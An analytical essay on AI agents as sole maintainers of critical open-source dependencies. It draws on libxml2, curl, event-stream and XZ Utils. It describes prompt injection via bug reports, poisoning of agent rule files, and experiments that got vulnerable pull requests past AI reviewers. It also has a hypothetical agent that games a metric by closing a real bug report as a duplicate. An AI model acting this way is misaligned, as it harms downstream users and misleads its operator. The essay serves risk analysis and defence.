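# AI Agents as Sole Maintainers of Widely Used Open-Source Dependencies: The Risks and the Safeguards

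## What a sole maintainer controls, and what an AI in that role would change

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Programmers usually assemble much of a program from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish for free, and those packages use other packages. A package that other software needs in order to build or run is called a dependency. Any company, project or person whose software includes a dependency is a downstream user of it, often without knowing. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) cites estimates that 80% to 90% of commercial software relies on open-source components.

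Open-source software depends heavily on very few packages. Tsakpinis and colleagues modelled how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect others, using 718,750 packages from PyPI, the registry from which Python packages are downloaded. About 80% of the total effect came from 0.1% of the packages, some 700 of them. The model uses only recent repository activity to measure maintenance, so the result is not a measure of actual harm, but it gives a fair idea of how much can depend on a few people.

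A maintainer decides which changes enter a project and publishes its releases. A sole maintainer is the only party that does either in practice. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code repository or a command line, to work through many steps with little or no human input between them. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, sets its instructions, pays for it and can stop it. Agents already do part of the upkeep of well-known projects. If one became the sole maintainer of a package that thousands of others depend on, it would inherit the maintainer's powers, some of which matter far more than others.

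### Which powers reach other people's machines

Maintainers spend much of their day on work other than programming. Open Source Guides' *What does it mean to be a maintainer?* describes answering bug reports, writing down what the project is for, setting up automatic tests and, above all, turning down changes that do not fit. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and the maintainer merges or rejects it. One maintainer's rule in the guide is "No is temporary, yes is forever," because whoever accepts a feature has to look after it from then on. A maintainer of the monitoring toolkit OpenTelemetry adds another task, training newcomers who may one day take over. When somebody reports a security flaw, the maintainer also has to judge the report, write or accept a fix and get it to users.

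A maintainer affects downstream users most directly by publishing a new version, because their tools will fetch it. Answering a report changes nothing on their computers, and merging changes the project's source code, which they rarely read. Appointing a successor affects them indirectly. In 2024, users of the compression library XZ Utils learned that a trusted newcomer had planted a backdoor. Ignoring a security report also affects users, because the vulnerability remains unfixed.

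*Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of projects' own rules, found that "committers" have direct access to a project's resources and can change the code without submitting a patch first. Publishing the code often requires a separate login. In *Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?*, Robertson (2026) describes how, in December 2023, Juliette Reinders Folmer could commit code to PHP_CodeSniffer, a checking tool for the PHP language, but had no login for the two services that delivered it to users. By her account, the owners declined to move the repository, and she carried on from a copy. The package kept its name, so existing users could follow.

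The opposite case is more common and worse for users. Someone writes a fix and it is merged into the source code, but the only account with publishing rights belongs to a person who has lost the password or is no longer interested in the project. The fix is never published, so people who install the package don't get it.

### The path of one release

The invented package tidydate turns dates into text. Its current version, 1.4.2, is published on npm, the JavaScript package registry. A contributor submits a correction for leap years.

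1. The maintainer reads the pull request and merges it. The source code now contains the correction, and no user has it yet.
2. The maintainer raises the version number to 1.4.3. By the convention that npm recommends, the last digit stands for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature that breaks nothing, and the first for a change that may break other people's code. This is a promise by the maintainer. The registry does not check that a "bug fix" only fixes a bug.
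3. The build system, the automation that tests code and turns it into a release, runs the tests and packs the files.
4. The release goes to the registry. Either the maintainer uploads it by hand or, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, describes, an automated workflow publishes it under an identity that the project has registered in advance.
5. Downstream users' tools ask the registry for tidydate and download what it offers.

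Suppose two downstream projects, Ash and Birch, both list tidydate with the range ^1.4.2. The caret means "this version or any later one before 2.0.0". Ash keeps no lock file, so the next time its server builds the program from scratch, npm installs 1.4.3 without anyone at Ash deciding to upgrade. Birch keeps a lock file, which, according to npm's *package-lock.json* page, records the exact version of every package in the last install and a fingerprint of its contents. Because 1.4.2 still satisfies the range, npm keeps Birch on that version until a person or an update tool refreshes the file. Until then, Birch misses any security fix in 1.4.3 but also avoids any malicious code in it, while Ash receives whatever 1.4.3 contains.

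There is usually no inspection between steps four and five. Linux distributions are an exception. In Fedora, an update to a regular release stays in a testing area until it has collected enough favourable votes or spent enough days there, normally seven, or fourteen for packages that a computer needs in order to start, according to supakeen's *The Fedora 45 Sausage Factory*. The language registries have recently added some obstacles too. With version 12, in July 2026, npm stopped running dependencies' installation scripts by default, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This blocks the quickest way for a downloaded package to do damage, but the package's code still runs when the downstream program calls it.

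Some installers also impose a cooldown, a waiting period before they accept a new release. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, the alternative installer pnpm has held back versions less than a day old by default since April 2026, while npm's equivalent is off by default. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of twelve attacks that used stolen maintainer credentials, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. This protection depends on other people examining the release in the meantime, so a day achieves little when the fault is subtle and nobody is looking. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns probably the best defence available, but describes them as a "hope" that somebody else will spot the attack.

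### How many packages rest on one person

In August 2025, the blog Open Source Security tried to count the projects with a single maintainer, using ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue of open-source projects. Of the 11.8 million projects listed, about 7 million had one maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so the true share is between 59% and 93%. Most of these projects have hardly any users, but about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads that month also had a single maintainer.

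Counts of one-person projects among the most downloaded packages disagree. Open Source Security found ten packages with over a billion monthly downloads, only one of them a one-person project. Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), from a company that scores packages for trustworthiness, puts the number at seven of the ten most downloaded. Ten packages are too few to support a conclusion either way, and the figure of half of 13,000 packages is more reliable. All such counts are also limited because they rely on lists of maintainers. A package with five listed maintainers may have only one who is still active, and a single account may belong to a whole team.

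*Weekend at Bernie's* (May 2026), a more recent count by the developer behind the blog nesbitt.io, traced 8,606 of the most depended-on packages across sixteen package managers to 5,874 repositories and examined a year of activity in each. It classed 48.8% as active and 20.2% as dormant, with little development but somebody still responding now and then. Another 12.1% were classed as dead because the owner had archived the project, or because people had filed reports or changes during the year and nobody with access had acted on them. The remaining 18.9% had received no reports, so the count couldn't test whether anyone would respond. Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had exactly one account with publishing rights.

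These numbers are also the best argument for letting agents maintain packages. The same count found 110 published security advisories for which no corrected version existed. An agent that could merge and release a fix the same afternoon would help the affected users more than an absent human, even if its judgement were in doubt. But the publishing rights it needs to release the fix would also let it release any other change.

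### Four degrees of delegation

How much of that right an agent holds varies a great deal, and "AI-maintained" can describe any of the following:

1. The agent suggests. It drafts a fix or comments on a pull request, and a person decides what to do with the draft.
2. The agent acts and a person approves each change. It sorts reports, writes code, runs tests and opens pull requests, but it cannot merge them.
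3. The agent acts alone under a person who can step in. It merges, and perhaps publishes, without asking. Somebody follows what it does and can reverse a change or take away its access.
4. The agent alone merges and publishes. It has an operator who could switch it off, but no person reviews its work as a matter of course.

A simple way to tell approval from supervision is to ask what happens when the human goes on holiday. If the human must approve each change, releases stop. If the human can intervene but doesn't have to approve changes, releases continue, and the agent in practice has sole control of the project until the human returns.

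The busiest known examples belong to the approval kind. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, handed the chores on his fifteen-year-old WordPress plugin to agents and advises others to do the same, provided they read every change and keep making the decisions. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes a larger operation at the company Vercel, whose AI SDK gets over 20 million npm downloads a week. Four weeks after Vercel started using its agents, they were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. In such arrangements, the agents typically hand finished changes back to a human to merge. Déramond (2026), in *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents*, has agents do most of the work on about ten repositories, including the web toolkit Bootstrap, while he answers one question at a time. Approval at that pace is a useful check only if the person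 reads the changes, and someone who approves everything unread has moved the project to the third degree without disclosing it.

Registries are trying to keep a human at the publishing step, with partial success. Since May 2026 npm has offered staged publishing, in which a release waits until somebody confirms it with a second login factor. GitHub, which runs npm, describes this as opt-in. From about January 2027, access tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish a release, only to stage one. But GitHub also encourages projects to use the automated workflows described in step four above, which don't need this confirmation. If a project's workflow publishes every merged change, an agent that can merge changes can also publish releases without a human confirming them.

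As of early December 2026, no public record shows a widely used package with an AI agent as its sole maintainer. The closest case is a small project. In *Week 1*, an agent called Hex reports receiving "sole ownership" of HeadlessTracker, a tool for following cryptocurrency holdings whose npm package had not yet been published. A ready-made tool listed on Pkg Stats' *auto-maintainer* page is advertised as able to review, merge and release changes with no human involved. Agents working under their own names remain rare in critical packages. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories and found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of the changes made in July 2026, up from 0.48% the previous August. Nearly all of that was people crediting an AI assistant. Agents were the named authors of 0.41%, about the same as a year before.

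None of this rules out an undeclared case, because a registry lists accounts, and an account looks the same whether a person or a program uses it. For now, any judgement about the risk has to rest on related evidence, such as human maintainers who left or were deceived, agents with less authority, and laboratory experiments.

### Hijacking, poisoning and quiet misalignment

A bad release from an AI maintainer could have three origins, which differ in who or what causes the harm.

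In hijacking, an outsider gains control of the maintainer's decisions or credentials. This happens regularly to human maintainers. Santos-Grueiro recounts that on March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, which many JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the web. An attacker could steal an agent's accounts in the same way. Unlike humans, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider who has no password places text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.

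Poisoning also starts with an outsider, who corrupts the model's training data, stored notes or rule files. Suppose a contributor slips a line into tidydate's rule file saying that changes to the time-zone tables need no review. The agent would follow that line in every later session, even after the contributor has gone. Rule files are already common enough for this to matter, since the survey of critical packages found instructions for coding agents in 353 repositories, or 6.21%.

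In quiet misalignment, the agent pursues something other than what its users need, without any outsider's involvement and with no visible failure. Suppose tidydate's operator judges the agent by the number of open bug reports. A user reports that the package occasionally saves the wrong year. The fault is hard to reproduce, so the agent closes the report as a duplicate. The operator is pleased because the tests pass and there are fewer open reports, but the package keeps saving wrong years in other people's databases.

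The three can look identical to downstream users, because in each case the release may come out of the usual build system with the usual cryptographic signature, which identifies the publisher but not the publisher's reasons. The remedies have little in common. Changing the passwords ends the theft of an account but leaves a poisoned rule file in place, and neither step would get the report about the wrong years reopened. For that, somebody has to compare the agent's decisions with what users needed, and a project with a sole maintainer has no second person whose job that is.

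## libxml2: why maintainers leave and how projects change hands

Libxml2 is a library for reading and checking XML, a text format in which programs store and exchange structured data. Daniel Veillard wrote it for the Linux desktop project GNOME and released it in early 2000. Its long-time maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, says that Apple later made it a core component of its operating systems and that Google and Microsoft followed (quoted in Brockmeier, 2025, *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*). *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*, published by Linuxiac, reports that practically every Linux distribution ships it too. Much of the XML that such a library reads comes from strangers, so a mistake in the library's code can let an attacker into the program that uses it.

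The library has lost its maintainer twice, in 2021 and in 2025. Both times it was Wellnhofer who left.

### Two resignations

Wellnhofer began contributing regularly around 2013. By 2017 he was doing much of the work, though Veillard still published the releases. In April 2021 a user asked why there had been no release for almost 18 months, and Veillard answered that his job kept him too busy. Wellnhofer resigned that July. In *Stepping down* (2021), he wrote of the maintainer's role, "I never really asked for it." He had funded his work with rewards from Google for finding security flaws in Chrome and for connecting projects to Google's automated testing service, and that income was running out.

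Nobody replaced Wellnhofer. In September, Jovanovic (2021), in *libxml2 maintenance going forward?*, counted 28 pull requests waiting for a decision and asked what it would take to become a maintainer. The queue had reached 32 when Barber, in *Development going forward*, complained that many of them fixed serious problems and were ready to merge. People were still writing fixes, but nobody with the right to accept them was doing so. The gap lasted more than five months, until Google donated enough for Wellnhofer to resume work for the rest of 2022. Veillard (2022), in *Resuming maintenance*, welcomed his announcement. According to Brockmeier, the project had received about $11,000 in total by mid-2025, $10,000 of it from Google.

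By May 2025 Wellnhofer was spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports. By custom, such a report stays secret, under an embargo, until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. He announced that he would instead publish reports at once and fix them whenever somebody had time. Brockmeier describes three reports, filed the day before by a researcher at a security company, that may have finally prompted the decision. In one, the researcher asked for an official vulnerability number and a patch date but supplied no patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about a hundred bugs of that kind and did not consider them critical to security. He also stopped maintaining the companion library libxslt, which he thought unlikely ever to have a maintainer again. He wrote that he would have liked to train successors for libxml2, "but there simply aren't any candidates".

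He turned out to be too pessimistic. In mid-September 2025 he declared the project "more or less unmaintained for now" in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, without giving a reason, and promised that until the end of the year he would fix anything the latest version had broken. A developer who had meanwhile taken over libxslt offered in the same thread to look after libxml2 as well. For a while, the repository had a notice that it was "foolish" to use the software on untrusted data. On December 9, Daniel Garcia Moreno and Iván Chavero became the maintainers of libxml2, as Chavero (2025) told the developers of the PostgreSQL database in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*.

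This second gap lasted about twelve weeks, and Wellnhofer was still doing some of the work. The first gap was worse for users because finished fixes sat in a queue. It was also when an agent with merge rights would have helped most.

The successors have done well so far. The March 2026 release fixed five numbered vulnerabilities, and GNOME's *libxml2 2.15.2* (2026) lists 46 changes by 20 people, 15 of whom were new to the project. Garcia Moreno made 15 of the changes and Chavero made two, so even with two maintainers, much of the work may depend on one. Wellnhofer made four. Another release with security fixes followed in September, and James (2026) passed the news on to a security mailing list in *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4*.

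The new maintainers have not promised users more than Wellnhofer did. Their security notice, which Chavero's message reproduces, describes the software as the work of hobbyists and volunteers, still advises against using it on untrusted data, and asks people not to press the developers for fixes. Libxml2 had been a very strong candidate for an AI maintainer because it was important and short of money and people, but later in 2026 Garcia Moreno added a "Strict No LLM / No AI policy".

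### Money, time and loss of interest

Wellnhofer's reasons were common ones. In a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by the company Tidelift, 60% were not paid for the work (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). *Maintainer burnout is real*, from the code-analysis company Sonar, presents survey results in which 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. They most often cited competing demands of life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% found the pay too low to make the work worthwhile. The question was about quitting "one of their projects", so the 22% can include people who dropped a minor package and still maintain others, and it does not measure how many left open source altogether.

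The psychologist Miranda Heath studied how maintainers burn out by reviewing the academic literature and 57 pieces of community material and interviewing seven developers. The software company Sentry funded the study. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* summarises the results. Burnt-out maintainers become irritable, snap at users, withdraw and grow cynical about the project. Heath identified six connected causes, including the difficulty of getting paid. Seven interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but it matters for security because a maintainer who is desperate for relief is poorly placed to vet whoever offers it. At XZ Utils, outsiders pressured the maintainer to share control.

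More recent figures on maintainers are scarce. OSI's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) draws on more than 700 responses, but they come from organisations that use open source, so they reflect users' experience rather than maintainers'.

Paying the maintainer helps, at least while the funding lasts. Sebastian Pipping maintains libexpat, the other widely used XML parser written in C. For much of ten years the work competed with his job, his chores and his social life, and in 2026 the project took what he calls a "security vacation". Pipping (2026) announced in *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich* that the city has funded him since August to work on libexpat as his regular job for up to six months. His first priority was five known, unfixed vulnerabilities.

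An agent has no day job or family and doesn't get tired of rude bug reports, so it would escape most of the pressures in these surveys, but its operator would not. The operator pays for the model, has other things to do and can lose interest, which would leave the package without a maintainer again. The package may then be worse off than libxml2 was. Wellnhofer gave three months' notice and was still contributing fixes the following year, when he could draw on what he remembered of the code. If an operator closes the agent's account, users have only the notes the agent happened to save.

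### What AI has done to the workload at curl

The work that wore Wellnhofer down, sorting security reports, has since grown enormously, mainly because of AI. The best record of this comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that six volunteers assess the project's security reports and make its decisions, although its founder, Daniel Stenberg, often gets credit for running it alone. The strain he describes is therefore that of a comparatively well-staffed project.

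In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Language models then made it easy to report invented ones. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one report that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened, and included a made-up debugging session. Someone had to read each such report closely enough to be sure it was nonsense. "We have to try to brake the flood in order not to drown," Stenberg told etn.se in *cURL removes bug bounties*. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

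According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), false reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, but accurate ones have replaced them in far greater numbers. By May, these were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours, he wrote in a post quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026* (2026). For several days in October, the team received about ten a day. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who made up reports, but it can't explain why so many others began sending good ones without pay. Better models are the likelier cause, since all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way.

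Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. Stenberg estimates in the slides that assessing a report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. In October he described all the key maintainers as overloaded, and curl began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help. He explains the change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The new policy is partway towards the one for which Wellnhofer had drawn criticism a year earlier. Stenberg concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so curl keeps serious flaws private.

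A test in November gives some idea of how far one could leave the assessing to a model. Curl had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service with which the AI company Anthropic searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and received 45 findings in a single email. The curl team's verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
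| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

It is impressive that 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real fault, but the AI was poor at judging which faults endanger anybody. Four in five findings were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. But Stenberg also found that AI tends to turn up problems no user has ever run into, often through combinations of options that nobody would use. The patch proposed in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

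A sole maintainer with this kind of judgement would issue security alerts for trivial faults, and every downstream user would have to look into them. Now and then it would also merge a change like the backwards one that people caught at curl. If one report in 45 were that bad and ten arrived each day, the agent would face such a report once or twice a week. This estimate is rough, since a second model or a good set of tests would catch some of them, and an agent that knew the project well might do better than an outside scanner.

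There is also good evidence that AI tools can help open-source projects. Engineers at the security company Aisle have used their AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. They have also written several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, has only praise for them and gives part of the credit to the "team of skilled humans" behind the tools. Google's agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, a figure that Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, takes from a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery. According to that paper, the extra code is still likely to mean more work for maintainers, because a human has to assess it.

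In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg reported a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests to curl that autumn and suspected that some contributors did not understand what their own agents had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

### Choosing a successor

Downstream users have few good options when a maintainer leaves and nobody steps in. Curl can encrypt connections with Mbed TLS, a library whose maintainers have announced that they will stop in April 2027. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, doubts that a new team will appear by then and may drop curl's support for the library that summer. Curl can manage without Mbed TLS, but removing libxml2 from a program built around it would be much harder. Linuxiac expected Linux distributions to end up carrying their own patches for libxml2, keeping their own copy of it or replacing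 it, and thought replacing it was practically impossible for now.

Private copies can also hide fixes that other users need. A commenter on Brockmeier's article, comex, compared Apple's published version of libxml2 with the release it was based on and found 448 kilobytes of differences, most of them unexplained. Many looked related to security. Apple had apparently taken most of these from newer versions of libxml2, but checking whether any were original fixes that other users needed would have been far too much work for a struggling volunteer. An agent could do this work without permission to merge or publish, so it is a better first job for an agent than running the project.

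When someone volunteers to take over a project, the checks on that person vary. Libxml2's were informal, at least in public. The volunteer in the announcement thread had been studying the code and had spare time, and nobody there asked for anything more. The newcomer who put a backdoor in XZ Utils could have offered the same qualifications.

When the XML package for the statistical language R needed a new maintainer, the R package registry, CRAN, looked for one itself. In January 2024 Uwe Ligges of CRAN asked on a mailing list for "a person volunteering to take over". The reply preserved in *new maintainer for CRAN package XML* came from a volunteer who had already set up a repository, an issue tracker and a virtual machine for testing the other packages that depend on XML. This preparation is much better evidence of suitability than a friendly message, because it shows that the volunteer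 had thought about downstream users. The decision was still slow, or at least not well publicised, as Eddelbuettel later asked whether CRAN had ever chosen anybody.

The Linux kernel has a written succession plan. Robertson notes that it sets deadlines for the maintainers to start a handover and for telling the community what happens next. A similar plan would have spared libxml2's contributors the uncertainty of 2021, when they could not find out whom to ask. Deadlines ensure that someone starts the handover, but not that anyone vets the successor.

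Ligges asked for a person because in 2024 there was little reason to expect anything else. An agent could now produce everything the XML volunteer had prepared, probably in an afternoon, and an account with a plausible name would not reveal that an agent had done the work. Such preparation used to be good evidence of commitment because it took up someone's evenings. It is weaker evidence now, so a registry that wants to know who will still be answering reports in two years has to ask who is behind the account.

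An agent would also have little trouble publishing a release. Under GNOME's *Maintainer's Guide* for libxml2, the maintainer updates the version number, inspects the package that the build system produces and adds a version tag to the source code, which sends the release to the download server. But Wellnhofer knew from fixing a hundred similar bugs which alarming reports could safely wait, and an agent couldn't learn that from the guide.

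Robertson advises projects to decide in advance who will approve fixes, who will release them and who can recover a lost account, to train those people, and to rehearse a handover before anyone leaves. A project run by an agent would need the same preparation. The operator would control its accounts, and if nobody else could recover them, a later volunteer could fix the code but not deliver it, as happened to Juliette Reinders Folmer with PHP_CodeSniffer.

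## event-stream and XZ Utils: takeovers through a handover

The volunteers who took over libxml2 appear to be honest, but in two earlier cases the volunteer was an attacker. The maintainers of event-stream, in 2018, and of XZ Utils, in 2022, each gave publishing rights to a stranger who seemed to be helping. Each attacker later used those rights against the package's users, without having to steal a password.

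### A package its author no longer wanted

Event-stream is a small JavaScript package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Dominic Tarr wrote it around 2011 and moved on within about a year, after writing something better. Event-stream became popular only afterwards, because the build tool Gulp used it in its examples. By 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, and Tarr, who had written more than 700 packages, no longer used it. "My maintenance of event-stream was basically ignoring it," he told the podcast Changelog in *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*.

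Late that summer, someone using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said the package had been useful and offered to spend a few hours a week on it. Nobody had ever offered before, and Tarr accepted at once. In his *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) explained that once the fun has gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He had shared publishing rights with others before, as npm authors commonly did. In the interview, he also described feeling guilty. Each change request took him at least twenty minutes to think through, and turning earnest strangers away had begun to bother him.

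The new maintainer, right9ctrl, started with harmless chores, such as updating dependencies and adding examples. On September 9, 2018, right9ctrl added a dependency called flatmap-stream. There was a good reason to add it, since a user had asked in 2015 for the function it provided and Tarr had liked the idea. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that event-stream requested flatmap-stream with a caret range, and that on October 5 a later version within that range came out containing malicious code. Many projects used a caret range for event-stream too, so they received both updates automatically.

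npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives September 9 as the date on which the malicious version arrived. The chronology of Arvanitis and colleagues is more detailed and probably right. If so, anyone who inspected the new dependency during its first four weeks would have found nothing wrong with it.

The code did nothing on most computers. npm explains that it targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and became active only when Copay's developers built a release. The resulting app would send the attacker the account data and private keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Anyone who has a private key can spend the coins. Copay at first denied that any affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code. Tarr told Changelog that the attack had failed completely, but he seems to have been mistaken,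 as Arvanitis and colleagues write that it directly affected several users.

The attacker exposed the malicious code by using an outdated function, which made nodemon, a programming tool that relied on event-stream, display an odd warning. *The event-stream vulnerability*, published by the cloud software foundation CNCF, calls this a small mistake. A developer reported the warning on October 29. On November 20, another user, Ayrton Sparling, worked out that it might be an attack and publicly asked why right9ctrl had been given access. On November 26, 52 days after the malicious version came out, npm removed it and took over event-stream.

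Tarr could do nothing by then. In the weeks after the handover he had given up about 340 packages in bulk, many of them to an account whose password he had deliberately forgotten. He had removed himself from event-stream because it already had another maintainer who seemed to be doing the job. He thinks if he had kept his access, he would have withdrawn the bad version as soon as somebody reported it, and the affair would never have made the news.

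### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils compresses files, and many Linux programs use its library. Lasse Collin designed the file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby in 2021. On October 29 of that year, somebody called Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch to the project's mailing list. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox used emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed.

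Collin merged Jia Tan's first change in February 2022 and had accepted four by April 22. That day, someone named Jigar Kumar complained that another of Jia Tan's changes was still waiting. On May 19, someone named Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time, and wrote that Jia Tan might have "a bigger role in the future".

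The messages then became harsher. On June 7 Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mainly because of long-term mental health problems. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On June 21 Ens expressed sympathy, told Collin to be aware of his limits and asked why he didn't hand over one of the two versions, since "the community desires more". On June 29 Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

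Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these correspondents, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Their influence is harder to judge, because Collin did have a backlog and had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst messages arrived. The pressure may have hastened a decision he was already close to making.

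Jia Tan acquired control in small steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub |
| November 30, 2022 | Bug reports, through an address shared with Collin |
| December 30, 2022, at the latest | The right to merge changes |
| March 18, 2023 | A first release published under Jia Tan's name |
| March 20, 2023 | Reports from Google's automated testing service |
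| January 19, 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Ordinary maintenance continued for nearly fourteen months between the first merges and the attack. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added files containing a hidden backdoor to the project's test data, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The package that users downloaded included code that activated the backdoor. This code was not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. Collin confirms this in his own account, published under the username Larhzu (2024), and adds that Jia Tan created and signed the releases. The signature was genuine because the attacker was entitled to sign releases.

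Testers soon ran into errors. Jia Tan published version 5.6.1 on March 9 with a plausible explanation for them, and pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new releases. An account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to do the same, and more unknown accounts backed the request.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found the attack. He had noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much computing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to XZ Utils. On March 29 Freund (2024) published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Few Linux distributions had adopted the two releases yet, and most of those had put them only in pre-release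 versions. More than two weeks later nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan, and Fortune (2024) wrote that a state was probably behind the operation.

Collin recovered the project more easily than Tarr could have. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's but restored it on April 2. Collin had also never shared access to the project's original website and repositories, so he could move everything back there. He published clean releases on May 29.

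A one-day cooldown would not have helped in either case, because the malicious version of flatmap-stream was available for over seven weeks and the first backdoored XZ release for almost five. The attackers were also the people users would normally have reported a problem to.

### The foundations' warning

In mid-April 2024 Ginn and Arasaratnam, the heads of two open-source foundations, warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that XZ Utils might not be an isolated case. A council at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails sent under different names. The senders wanted the foundation to update a popular project to fix "critical vulnerabilities" that they did not specify, and to make them maintainers although they had contributed little. The foundation gave none of them access. It saw a similar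 pattern at two projects it did not host and alerted those projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

This attempt was much cruder than the one at XZ Utils, where the newcomer had done months of real work before gaining any rights, so the refusal doesn't prove that the council would have stopped someone like Jia Tan. But the council had several people who could compare the emails, and none of them would have gained free time by agreeing.

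The alert lists warning signs that a program could look for, including unknown people who vouch for each other, demands for quick action and files that humans cannot read. It also advises maintainers to notice how a conversation makes them feel, because self-doubt or a feeling of not doing enough may be a sign of manipulation. An AI maintainer could check for the other signs but probably could not use this advice.

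### Would the same pressure work on an AI?

Maintainer fatigue contributed to both handovers, and an agent would not tire. It would have answered Jia Tan's patches within minutes, so Kumar would have had no delays to complain about, and it would not have needed a co-maintainer. But the attackers became maintainers only to get their code to users. If an agent merges changes on its own, an attacker can skip the handover and keep submitting changes until the agent accepts a malicious one.

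There is evidence that this kind of persistence works. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for pull requests containing real vulnerabilities. By repeatedly refining the descriptions, they got 32 of 33 vulnerabilities past AI review systems of the kind companies use. Cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. A human might become wary of someone who keeps resubmitting the same change, but an agent that starts every review afresh would not, unless it kept a record of earlier attempts. An attacker can also rehearse in private on a copy of a publicly available model, which Jia Tan could not do with Collin.

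Guilt is harder to assess. Nobody can say with confidence whether a model feels guilt, but it matters more here whether the model gives in when it disappoints someone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews studies in which models abandoned correct answers after a user objected, and in which people rating models' answers tended to prefer agreement. Training on such ratings could lead a model to behave much as Collin did out of guilt. These studies date from 2023 to 2025 and mostly concern ordinary questions, so they are weak evidence about how a current agent would handle a demand for publishing rights. An operator could also forbid the agent to grant those rights, which would make the demand pointless.

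Gratitude would probably have the least effect on an agent. Tarr was delighted because the stranger was taking over a job he didn't want, but an agent has no free time to regain. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) lists making the recipient feel indebted among ways to influence a model, but the listing is not evidence that this works on an AI maintainer. The operator is a more promising target. A stranger who offered to pay the model bill in exchange for a share of control would be making much the same offer that Tarr received.

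An earned reputation would probably still help an attacker. In another experiment from *Trusting the Tool*, Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models code along with information about who had written it, or a note that an earlier analysis had found it safe or vulnerable. The extra information influenced all eight models. It mainly changed how readily they raised an alarm and had little effect on their ability to tell bad code from good. If the information made an author look trustworthy, a model would therefore raise fewer false alarms but also fewer correct ones.

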